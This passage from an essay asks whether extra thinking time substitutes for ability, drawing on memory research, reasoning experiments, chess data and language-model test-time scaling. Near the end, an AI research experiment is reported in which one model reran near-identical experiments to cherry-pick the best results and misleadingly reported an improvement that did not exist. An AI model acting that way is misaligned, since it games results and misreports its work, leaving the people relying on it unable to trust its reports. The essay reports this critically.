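To check that the codes were responsible, Chase and Ericsson gave him digits that could not be running times. His span at first fell almost to its level before training, though he recovered somewhat by finding new tricks, such as treating 564 as a time of 6:04. When every group could be a running time, his average span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

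Codes alone could not have taken him to 79 digits, because seven groups of four digits make only 28. His progress stalled at 18 digits, when he found it hard to keep more than three or four groups in order. He got past this by arranging his groups into larger groups, and later by adding another level above those (Chase and Ericsson, 1979). Another trainee built an elaborate code from dates and times of day but never planned her groups in advance, and she got stuck at about 18 digits. The researchers also taught SF's whole system to a second runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of SF at the same stage. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* (1987) reports that two young adults with average spans learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits, so SF was not unique.

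His working memory did not grow, however. He almost always used groups of three or four digits and never combined more than four groups at the same level. After three months of practice with digits, the researchers tested him on consonants, and he could repeat only about six. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory within seconds. In one test he had to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling the digits, which should have erased anything he was remembering only by rehearsing it. He lost little except the last group. By the end of his training he could also recall more than 90 per cent of all the digits he had heard in an hour's session, whereas most people remember almost none.

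In 1995 Ericsson and the psychologist Walter Kintsch extended this explanation to skilled activities in general and called it long-term working memory. They proposed that experts store what they are working on in long-term memory and keep only a few cues in working memory, each of which brings back a large amount of material. Ordinary readers do this too. Most people who stop reading a novel to take a phone call can pick up the story again within a sentence or two, although they cannot have held the plot in working memory while they talked.

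An emulated person could develop many such skills. At four hours a day, 250 hours of practice takes about two months, so they could learn nearly 6,000 skills in a thousand years, or fewer allowing for the time needed to keep them up. But Ericsson and Kintsch thought the method works only when people know a lot about the material and can foresee what they will need to recall. SF already knew hundreds of running times, and he knew exactly how the experimenters would test him. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem has neither advantage. Long-term working memory therefore offers large gains in sense (b) of "smarter" in subjects the person has practised, but little help when they start a new one.

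### What a chunk hides

SF could store 79 digits, but he could not consider them all together. When the researchers gave him one group of digits from a list and asked for a neighbouring group, he took an average of 4.4 seconds if both belonged to the same larger group and 10 seconds if they did not. An hour later he could almost never say which group had come before or after another. Halford's problems depend on the relations between items, and being able to store many items does not provide those relations.

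Chunking can reduce the number of variables in a relation as well as the number of items in a list. Halford, Wilson and Phillips illustrate this with physics. Suppose that a car with a mass of 1,000 kilograms covers 20 metres in one second and, five seconds later, covers 10 metres in one second. The average force that slowed it depends on the mass *M*, two distances, two short times, and the time *t* between the measurements:

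*F* = *M* × (*s*₂/*t*₂ − *s*₁/*t*₁) ÷ *t*

Including the force, that makes seven quantities, too many for anyone to relate at once. But a physics student has learned to treat distance divided by time as a single quantity, speed. The two speeds are 20 and 10 metres per second. Dividing the change in speed by five seconds gives another single quantity, an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. Multiplying this by the mass gives a force of −2,000 newtons, where the minus sign means the force acted against the motion. Finding each speed means relating three quantities, finding the acceleration means relating four, and finding the force means relating three, so no step exceeds the limit.

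But someone using a chunk does not see the relations inside it. Suppose the device for measuring distance reads 10 per cent too high. Both speeds, the acceleration and the force then come out 10 per cent too high, and the force appears to be 2,200 newtons. If the distances are right but the figure for the mass is 10 per cent too high, the result is the same force. Someone who thinks only in terms of force, mass and acceleration cannot tell the two mistakes apart. They have to unpack acceleration into speeds and speeds into distances before they can consider the device as a possible cause.

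Unpacking a chunk takes a moment, so someone working with a theory of a thousand chunks stacked on one another has to guess which ones to open. A sped-up emulated person would have time to open them all in turn. But if the problem lies in how six variables from six different chunks interact, opening all six at once brings back the load on working memory that chunking had removed.

Breaking a problem into steps can lose information too, and Halford and colleagues give a test for when it does. Suppose that John plays tennis at the school, and that John and Mark both play football at the park. Two lists can hold these facts, one of who plays what and one of where they play each game. Combining the lists gives back exactly the original facts. Now suppose that Mark also plays football at the school. The second list must then give both places for football, so combining the lists falsely implies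 that John plays football at the school. Splitting the facts in other ways also fails, so a person has to consider player, game and place together. People can manage three variables, but not a problem that ties eight together in this way, unless they find a new chunk that suits it.

### What paper replaces

Writing information down stores it outside working memory, where it doesn't fade and people don't have to use attention to keep refreshing it.

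Halford's participants, however, failed even with the bar charts in front of them, because they could not relate enough of the data at once. Having information on a page does not increase how much of it a person can consider together.

They would probably have succeeded with a slower method. A five-way interaction between variables that each have two values involves 32 bars. Someone can subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue to four, two and one. That takes 31 subtractions, and no step involves more than two numbers and their difference. With a pencil and an hour, an ordinary person could find the size and direction of the interaction. In sense (c) they would have the answer that a mind with a larger working memory would see at a glance, though they still couldn't see it at a glance themselves.

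They would also need to know the method. Halford and colleagues argue that people can invent a step-by-step procedure only if they grasp enough of the problem's structure to plan it, and that otherwise someone has to teach them. They cite a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller. If five days after the day before yesterday is a Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this maddening to work out in their heads, even though it involves only days of the week. On paper, with *x* for today, it becomes *x* − 2 + 5 = Friday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. The hard part is setting up the equation. But trial and error can replace a plan when there are few enough things to try, so someone who could not set up the equation could still find the answer quickly by trying each of the seven days.

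How far an emulated person could get this way depends on how many variables act together. Suppose they are studying a system with 100 variables and suspect that four of them combine to cause some effect. There are about 3.9 million groups of four, and checking them all at ten seconds each, eight hours a day, would take less than four subjective years. If the effect depends on ten variables, there are about 17 trillion groups, and checking them at that pace would take more than 16 million years, even if someone could assess ten variables in ten seconds. An expert would skip almost all of these groups, because years of experience would suggest which variables belong together. In a subject that nobody has studied, the emulated person would have to acquire that experience alone, starting from relations among four variables or fewer.

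## Whether people reach better answers when they think for longer

An emulated person who had to check every group of ten variables would need millions of years, because the number of groups grows so quickly with their size. The work needed for many planning problems grows in a similar way, and even an enormous speed-up helps only a little with those. For other problems the work grows slowly, and a faster mind could get through far more of them. But extra thinking time helps only someone who uses it well, and experiments with puzzles and records of chess games give some idea of how well people do.

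### How much further a faster mind can see

Suppose someone has *b* options at each step of a plan. There are *b*² plans of two steps, *b*³ of three, and so on. In the time it takes to examine *N* plans, the person can therefore look log *N* / log *b* steps ahead. Speeding them up *S* times lets them examine *S* × *N* plans, so they see further by

log(*S* × *N*) / log *b* − log *N* / log *b* = log *S* / log *b*

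If the number of options at each step is the same, a speed-up adds as many steps for a beginner as for someone who already sees a long way ahead. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. A player who examined all of them would see only 2.6 moves further at 10,000 times the speed, counting each side's moves separately. Good players consider only a few moves in each position, so they gain more moves from the same speed-up.

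| Options at each step | Extra steps at 1,000 times the speed | At 10,000 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 12.6 |

Better judgment can help more than speed. A player who looks ten moves ahead and considers six options each time has 6¹⁰ lines of play to examine, or about 60 million. If experience lets them immediately dismiss three of the six options at each move, they have only 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. That is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times fewer, so the better judgment helps as much as a thousandfold speed-up. For a player looking 20 moves ahead, it helps as much as a millionfold speed-up. However, the judgment has to be right, because a player who dismisses the winning move will not find it by thinking faster.

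Speed helps much more when the work grows slowly with the size of the problem. Someone 10,000 times faster can proofread 10,000 times as many pages, or compare every pair of items in a collection 100 times as large. Speed also helps more when people can check partial results. A lock with ten six-position wheels has about 60 million settings, and trying them all at one a second would take nearly two years. If each wheel clicked at its correct position, 60 tries would be enough. Crosswords are similar, because each correct word helps confirm the words that cross it. So are long proofs that a mathematician can split into smaller results and check one at a time. An emulated person would gain most on problems like these, and least on problems where they could not tell whether they were on the right track until they finished.

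### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Some problems need almost no search, yet people still get them wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Many psychologists explain such mistakes by distinguishing quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which unlike intuition needs working memory. In the standard account, intuition supplies the tempting answer and deliberation sometimes corrects it. If so, extra time should help people who use it to deliberate.

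*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) tested this account by having people answer each problem twice, first with whatever came to mind and then with as much time as they liked. Some problems asked which group a person probably belonged to. For example, if 995 computer technicians and five boxers attend an event, is a strong attendee more likely to be a technician or a boxer? The description suggests a boxer, but that is the better bet only if boxers are more than 199 times as likely as technicians to be strong. Other problems asked whether a conclusion followed logically. For example, "roses are flowers" is true, but it does not follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water".

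The researchers ran four experiments with 419 people in total, taking increasing care to prevent deliberation before the first answer. In some experiments people had only three seconds, about as long as it takes to read the problem. In others they had to remember a pattern of dots while they answered. The results hardly changed. The table gives the averages for problems with a tempting wrong answer.

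| First answer | Final answer | Problems about groups | Problems about logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Right | Right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 6% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

Reconsidering raised the share of right answers by about seven percentage points on the problems about groups and by only two on the problems about logic. Of the final answers that were right, 74.8 per cent on the problems about groups and 87.6 per cent on those about logic had been right from the start. People who began with a wrong answer corrected it only about one time in seven on the problems about groups and one time in nine on those about logic.

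Confidence helps to explain why people keep their first answer. Those who kept it were very sure of it, whether or not it was right. Those who changed their minds had been less sure at first and took longer over their final answer. An emulated person might have a year to spare for a problem but would have little reason to use it if their first answer felt certain.

These experiments let people decide when to stop, so they do not show what would happen if people had to think for longer. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, came closer to testing that. They gave 1,706 people 12 statistical reasoning problems online and told some to answer at once, some to reflect deeply, and others only to give their best answer. Earlier studies had lacked a comparison group like the last one. The people who rushed took about 25 seconds a problem and got 52.2 per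 cent right. Those who worked at their own pace took 33 seconds and got 58.9 per cent right, and those who reflected took 41 seconds and got 61.6 per cent right. Rushing therefore lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, while reflecting raised it by only 2.7 points, a gain that was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in the others.

Larger rewards do not seem to help much either. Lawson and colleagues describe an experiment in Nairobi that offered people about a month's salary for right answers. The participants took much longer over the problems but did hardly any better on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a short test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, the share of right answers rose from about 35 to 48 per cent. Most people can do the arithmetic in that test once they make the effort.

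Knowledge made a bigger difference than time in the experiment by Lawson and colleagues. One of their problems describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who took part in demonstrations as a student. Most people rank it as more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. At least a day earlier, the researchers had given the same people two easy questions on the rule behind each problem, to test whether they could apply it when nothing tempted them to break it. For the Linda problem, one question was whether Sally's car is more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. Among people who worked at their own pace, those who had missed both easy questions about a rule got 26.5 per cent of the matching hard problems right, compared with 68.5 per cent for those who had answered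 both correctly.

The 42-point gap exaggerates what someone would gain from learning the rule, because the researchers only measured who knew it and did not teach it to anyone. People who know one rule of statistics tend to know others and to reason better generally, and knowing an unrelated rule went with a gap of nearly 31 points. The difference of about 11 points is a rough estimate of what the particular rule contributes, and it is still four times the gain from reflection. The researchers found no sign that reflection helped most when people knew the right rule, though it might have helped them notice a rule they had overlooked.

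Reflection clearly helps with the bat-and-ball problem, but many people still get it wrong. In a pilot study for the same paper, 8 of 88 people answered correctly at first, and 28 did after thinking again. Stronger prompts do not persuade everyone either. *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (2023), by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, covers 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on this problem. According to its abstract, quoted in Thingfinder's *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), the wrong intuition "often survives whatever further reflection can be induced". Many people held on to it even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a summary by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, nearly half of the online participants still answered 10 cents after the researchers told them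 that this was wrong.

Some of those participants may not have been trying, since online studies pay little. Meyer and Frederick also doubt that most people who get the problem right do so by intuition, which the results of Bago and De Neys might suggest. Byrd asked people to think aloud as they worked, and estimates that between 20 and 80 per cent of correct answers involve no reflection, with the higher figures coming from the bat-and-ball problem. Whichever side is right, many people who get the answer wrong are not short of time, since checking that 10 cents and $1.10 make $1.20 takes a few seconds.

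### The nine-dot problem

Insight problems are puzzles that people can solve only by dropping an assumption they may not know they are making. In the nine-dot problem, a person has to draw four straight lines through three rows of three dots without lifting the pen. This is possible only if some lines extend outside the square that the dots form. Most people try to keep the lines inside it, although the instructions do not ask for this, and few solve the puzzle in the minutes that a laboratory session allows. When the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people in 1981 that the lines could go outside the square, most still failed.

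The hint may do so little because it makes the search much longer. Someone who tries only paths that start, turn and end on dots has nine places to start and eight choices for the end of each of the four lines. That makes 9 × 8⁴ = 36,864 paths, and none of them works. Taking the hint and including points one space beyond the dots on every side gives 25 points and 25 × 24⁴ paths, or about 8.3 million. These include the solution, but there are 225 times as many paths to search.

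At ten seconds a path and eight hours a day, the shorter search would take less than two weeks and the longer one nearly eight years. An emulated person running 1,000 times faster could complete the longer search in three calendar days. They might not need the hint, because after two weeks of failure they would have tried every path they thought possible and would have strong reason to suspect that they had misunderstood the rules.

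More time can therefore make up for a missing insight if someone can try everything their mistaken view of the problem allows. This is easy in the nine-dot puzzle but much harder in science. A physicist who starts from a false assumption rarely runs out of things to try within it, so failure may never force them to question it.

### What chess players do with more time

Chess shows how thinking time affects skilled people, because the clock limits how long they can think and their moves can be checked with strong programs. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, compared leading grandmasters' classical games, played at about three minutes a move, with rapid games the same players played at less than 30 seconds a move in a yearly tournament in Monaco. They counted a move as a blunder if a program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best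 move available. Gobet's reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, gives their figures as 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones. For someone who makes 40 moves a game, that is one blunder every five games at the slower speed and one every three or four at the faster.

Chabris and Hearst called the loss of quality in faster chess games "definite and substantial". Gobet disputes this, since players with less than a sixth of the time blundered only 36.5 per cent more often. He thinks such a large cut in time would have hurt grandmasters more if they relied mainly on searching through lines of play. He takes the result as support for the view that they rely on recognising familiar patterns, which guide their search. He also warns that a program set to find blunders misses small errors, and that top players probably lose more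 games through accumulated small errors than through blunders.

By the same figures, thinking six times as long removed about a quarter of the blunders. If every further sixfold increase removed another quarter, thinking 10,000 times as long would leave about one blunder per 1,000 moves. That would take 500 hours per move, so the estimate goes far beyond what the data can support.

People can also learn to use limited time better. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the Monaco rapid games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves for 1993 to 1998 and 5.84 for 2002 to 2007. They think players got better at quick decisions because the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games from about 2000. The later players also had higher ratings, which may account for some of the improvement.

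In larger collections of chess games, the moves players spend longer on tend to be worse. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) analyses online games in which each player had three minutes in total, and finds that players blundered more often on the moves they spent longer on. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) finds that faster decisions also tended to be better in professional games. This pattern doesn't show that thinking for longer makes moves worse, because players slow down when a position puzzles them, so the slow moves are mostly the difficult ones.

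*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) finds both patterns in the same 106,391 moves. Players were 2.2 percentage points more likely to depart from a chess program's choice for each extra minute they spent on a move, and 8.9 points less likely for each extra hour they had left on the clock. The second figure is better evidence about the value of time, because time left on the clock depends less on the difficulty of the current position.

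A better test keeps the position the same and changes only the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) does this with a model that imitates human players and takes account of their remaining time. The test used 183,426 positions from real games in which the player was short of time. Given the real clock, the model blundered about as often as the humans had. When it was given a comfortable amount of time in the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent. In the worst time trouble, a version that ignored the clock played better than the humans by about 0.15 of a pawn a move. These results estimate how much worse people play when rushed, but not how much a player who already had plenty of time would gain from having more.

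Moxley and colleagues (2012) tested deliberation more directly by showing expert players complex positions and varying how long they could think before choosing a move. *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012), in eSchool News, reports that the results favoured thinking over intuition. Time may matter most in tactics, where a player must work out a short sequence of moves exactly. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared players at three levels of skill and found that the weaker ones had more trouble with tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure.

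### Whether a weaker player can catch up by thinking longer

Chess players of every standard may gain something from extra time, but a weaker player can't necessarily use it to match a stronger one. Matching a stronger player by taking longer is close to sense (c) of "smarter", in which a mind counts as equal to a better one if it eventually reaches the same answers. Adriaan de Groot, who studied how chess masters think, observed that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes, which is 180 times as long. De Groot also found that world-class players did not examine many more moves than weaker experts but turned to the promising ones much earlier, which means a smaller *b* in the arithmetic of search.

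Garry Kasparov played matches against national teams, facing between four and eight opponents at once, so each of them had several times as long to think about a move as he did. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, by Gobet and the psychologist Herbert Simon, reports that he performed only slightly below his usual rating. Gobet later put his median performance at 2,682, about the same as the average rating of the elite field at Monaco in 1996, which was 2,684.

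These comparisons involve minutes of thought, and the strong amateur might do better with a week than Euwe did in five seconds. Correspondence chess, which gives players days for each move, would once have been a good test, but its players now use chess programs. The amateur could eventually work out everything that matters in a position decided by a short forced sequence. But when the advantage appears only 30 moves later, they would have to judge which lines to follow, and the stronger player does that better.

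### From minutes to decades

Someone who worked on one problem for eight hours a day over ten years would spend about 105 million seconds on it, more than two million times the 41 seconds the reflective group spent in Lawson and colleagues' experiment. It would be unwise to extrapolate that far. The experiments are better evidence of people's habits than of their limits. They show that people often stop thinking when an answer feels right, and an emulated person would start with the same habit.

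However, decades allow time for learning as well as reflection. Lawson and colleagues cite several studies in which short, immersive training helped people avoid biases. A few hours of teaching may therefore do more than any amount of unaided reflection. An emulated person could take full courses in probability, logic and algebra, and practise until the right method came to mind as quickly as the tempting wrong answer. Someone who automatically writes the bat-and-ball problem as *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10 may still think of 10 cents, but will soon see that this is wrong.

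Such learning also reduces how much a person has to search. A chess player sped up 10,000 times who never learned anything would see a few moves further and then stop improving. If the same player spent 20 subjective years studying their own mistakes, they would also have fewer moves to consider in each position. Experiments with fixed time limits measure the gain from searching further but almost none of the gain from learning, so they probably understate how much a person would improve over centuries of study.

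The gain would still depend on people finding out about their mistakes. In chess, a bad plan eventually loses the game. A computer program with an error in it may crash, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. But someone with a mistaken theory of why Rome fell could defend it for 500 years without finding a fact that forced them to abandon it, and the extra thinking might only make them better at defending it. Some participants kept to 10 cents even after the researchers told them it was wrong, which is clearer feedback than most historians get.

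An emulated person could learn any rule already in the library, but would have to discover the others. People gambled with dice for thousands of years before Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out, in 1654, how to divide the stakes fairly when a game ends early. Gamblers had plenty of time, a strong interest in the answer and constant practice, but they lacked a way of counting the possible outcomes, which a teenager can now learn in an afternoon.

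## What happens when machines are given more time to think

Programmers can repeatedly restart a computer program from the same state, let it take more steps before it answers, and score the result. This test wouldn't work on a person, because nobody can erase the memory of a ten-minute attempt before giving the same person ten hours. Faster hardware alone would not change the program's answer, so the experiments vary the number of steps, which is what extra subjective time would give an emulated person.

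### Game programs

A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, so its strength depends partly on how many positions it has time to examine. Programs, like human players, have Elo ratings. If one side's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, it should score this share of the points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10⁻ᵈᐟ⁴⁰⁰)

A lead of 70 points means about 60 per cent, and a lead of 200 about 76 per cent.

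By an old rule of thumb, doubling a chess program's time adds about 70 points to its rating. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a LessWrong post, describes a match between two copies of Stockfish, one with 90 seconds for every 40 moves and the other with 45. The copy with more time finished only 14 points ahead, though luck could easily shift the result of a 100-game match by 20 points. Longer series of games also show the gain shrinking as thinking time increases. When Komodo Dragon 2.5 played against itself, going from one second to two was worth 55 points, and the next three doublings were worth 47, 44 and 34.

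Each doubling thus added roughly 15 per cent less than the one before. If that continued, a further 10,000-fold increase in the program's thinking time would add about 170 points, compared with about 930 at a steady 70 points per doubling. Four numbers are too few for so long an extrapolation, but there is a general reason to expect the gains to shrink. A program that already plays almost perfectly has little room to improve with extra time, as a contributor to the chess programmers' forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* points out.

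Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measures how far extra thinking can replace ability in programs that play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The programs used a method called AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. During a game, the network suggests moves and judges positions, and a search uses these judgments to look ahead. Computing power can therefore go into training before the game or into search during it. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and had them play one another.

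On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training made up for about 15 times less search, so a network with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search to play equally well. Within this range, a weaker player did match a stronger one by thinking longer, as sense (c) of "smarter" requires. But the searches covered only 1 to 512 positions, and each network's gains from searching more eventually levelled off. The best programs also played perfectly on these small boards, so they had no room to improve and others could catch up. "Training" here includes using a larger network, so it mixes a better design with more learning.

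Jones was surprised that training and search could be exchanged so easily, because he had expected search to need much less compute. He suggests that search has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play in every position. An emulated person would face a similar choice between working on one problem for a year and using the year for study that might help with hundreds.

Jones also found that a program trained with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. He says the match may be a coincidence. If it is not, more computing power acts like extra draws, and a player would need 99 times as much as an otherwise equal rival to win 99 times in 100.

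### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a network whose connection strengths stay fixed. This takes about as much computation for an easy token as for a hard one, so a model that answers immediately can do very little computation on a hard question. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Each token of working is added to the text that determines the next, so the model can build on partial results as a person does with notes on paper. Users can often cap the amount of working, or choose a level such as low, medium or high.

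More time to think has helped models most on problems they can solve step by step. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), models that reason at length do well at competition mathematics, but on questions that depend mainly on knowledge the gains level off, and more reasoning can even make results worse. A model that never learned the year of a treaty cannot work it out by thinking longer, and neither could an emulated person who never learned it and had no library.

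Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers by asking for different amounts of reasoning, from none up to 16,384 tokens for some models. They also let each model answer every question five times without a set budget and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the reasoning was, so they had to construct new tasks to find a decline.

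One task was to count two things, such as an apple and an orange, after reading some irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant statements in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it did better with longer reasoning when the distraction was computer code. But o3 had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One described a room of people who might share birthdays and then asked how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant sentences made such questions easier for o3, apparently because they no longer looked like the famous puzzles.

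Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied on study hours when it answered at once, but when it reasoned for longer it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. A person who reflects for years on a plausible theory without looking at new cases might go wrong in a similar way.

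The third kind of task was logic puzzles in which clues about several people determine who sits where. When the models chose how long to reason, their longest answers were the least accurate. In these answers, they tended to try every possible arrangement and to doubt correct deductions. However, an answer may be long because the model has already gone wrong, just as chess players spend longer on moves that puzzle them. The runs with a requested budget are a better test of whether length itself does harm, and their results on the logic puzzles were mixed. As the budget grew, Claude Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered.

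Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the right training can remove some of the decline. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, before special training, models answering questions about sound did much worse when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good steps as well as good answers, their accuracy rose with the length of their reasoning to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, which the model reached with only 35 to 40 tokens. These models had to learn to use extra time well, and even then more time helped only up to a point.

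### Weaker models with more time

A few recent tests come close to comparing a weaker model given more time with a stronger one given less. In a pilot experiment described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Nearly twice the time therefore made up for using the weaker model, although people did part of the thinking in both groups.

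*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) compared some of the same models without human help. Each model had to write instructions for producing text that an automatic judge would score highly. It could learn the judge's criteria only from the scores, and the researchers varied how many scores it got. Fable 5 did best when scores were scarce, but at the largest budget it stopped improving and ended up around the level of Opus 4.6. The weaker model caught up, but it had been given more feedback, not just more time.

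In another test, the weaker model took longer and still scored lower. OpenAI ran two of its models on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks that involve operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes a task and scored 65.7 per cent, while the newer GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes and scored 72.6 per cent. These are the times the models happened to take, so the results don't show what Sol would have scored with five hours.

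The programmer Simon Willison quotes another comparison, from a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 at its best, 13.1 points more than Fable 5. Reducing Sol's reasoning to a medium level lowered its score by only 1.7 points, leaving it 11.4 points ahead at about a quarter of Fable 5's cost. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, Fable 5 scored 80 per cent and Sol 64.6. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in that test are faulty. Even so, which model is stronger may depend on the task, and it would be a mistake to treat ability as one quantity that time either can or cannot replace.

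### Long runs on research problems

Inventing something new is closer to what an emulated scholar would do with centuries to think. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention, a method by which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

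On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model misleadingly reported one. Both models used some of their budget to rerun nearly identical experiments and reported the best results. Fable 5 wrote in its working that these reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

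This kind of repetition makes a useless method look good. If a method has no effect, but chance typically moves its score by a point from one run to the next, the best of ten runs will on average look 1.5 points better than it should, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points better. An emulated scientist with centuries to repeat experiments could fool themselves in the same way unless they kept count of their failures.

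Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar difficulty. Agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Neither experiment shows what ten times the budget would have achieved.

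The results in mathematics have been very different. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that, under the equations for fluid flow, a fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. Roughly 10,000 copies of an AI agent working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars".

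The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 1,200 years to say that much. This is the closest example yet to the thought experiment's centuries of thinking, though thousands of agents shared the work and exchanged messages.

It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the amount of work. The model was new, and OpenAI calls it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Its training continued during the project, and the team switched the agents to an improved version partway through. Staff also moved agents from other problems, gave them a solution that another group of agents had found to a related problem, and combined the most useful ideas from different groups.

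Some evidence points towards ability rather than time. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of earlier models, before their breakthrough that August, whereas the newer model needed days. But two people consulting a model over a year may use far less computation than 10,000 agents use in a week, and the two teams proved different results. OpenAI had also heard a rumour that someone had solved a problem of this kind, which gave it a good reason to keep trying. To separate time from ability, someone would have to give an older model the same 130 billion tokens and hints, and OpenAI's announcement does not describe such a run.

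In November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independent checking programs accepted the proof. His draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and leaves thirteen steps unproved.

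*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Alpöge's timeline as 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. Mathematicians had spent more than a century and a half on the problem, so lack of time was clearly not the only obstacle, but they had also used that time to develop methods on which the new proof depends. Alpöge brought a plan for combining two quite different ideas, and says that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The credit therefore belongs partly to him, to earlier mathematicians, to the model's knowledge of their work and to its speed, and no experiment has measured how much each contributed.

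Someone who wrote 100 lines of Lean a day would need about 465 years to write the proof's 17 million lines. Within a week, however, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, which the same person could write in about two years. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, but only someone who already knew the shorter route could have avoided it. An emulated mathematician with centuries to spare could take the long route, provided they had the ideas needed to start it.

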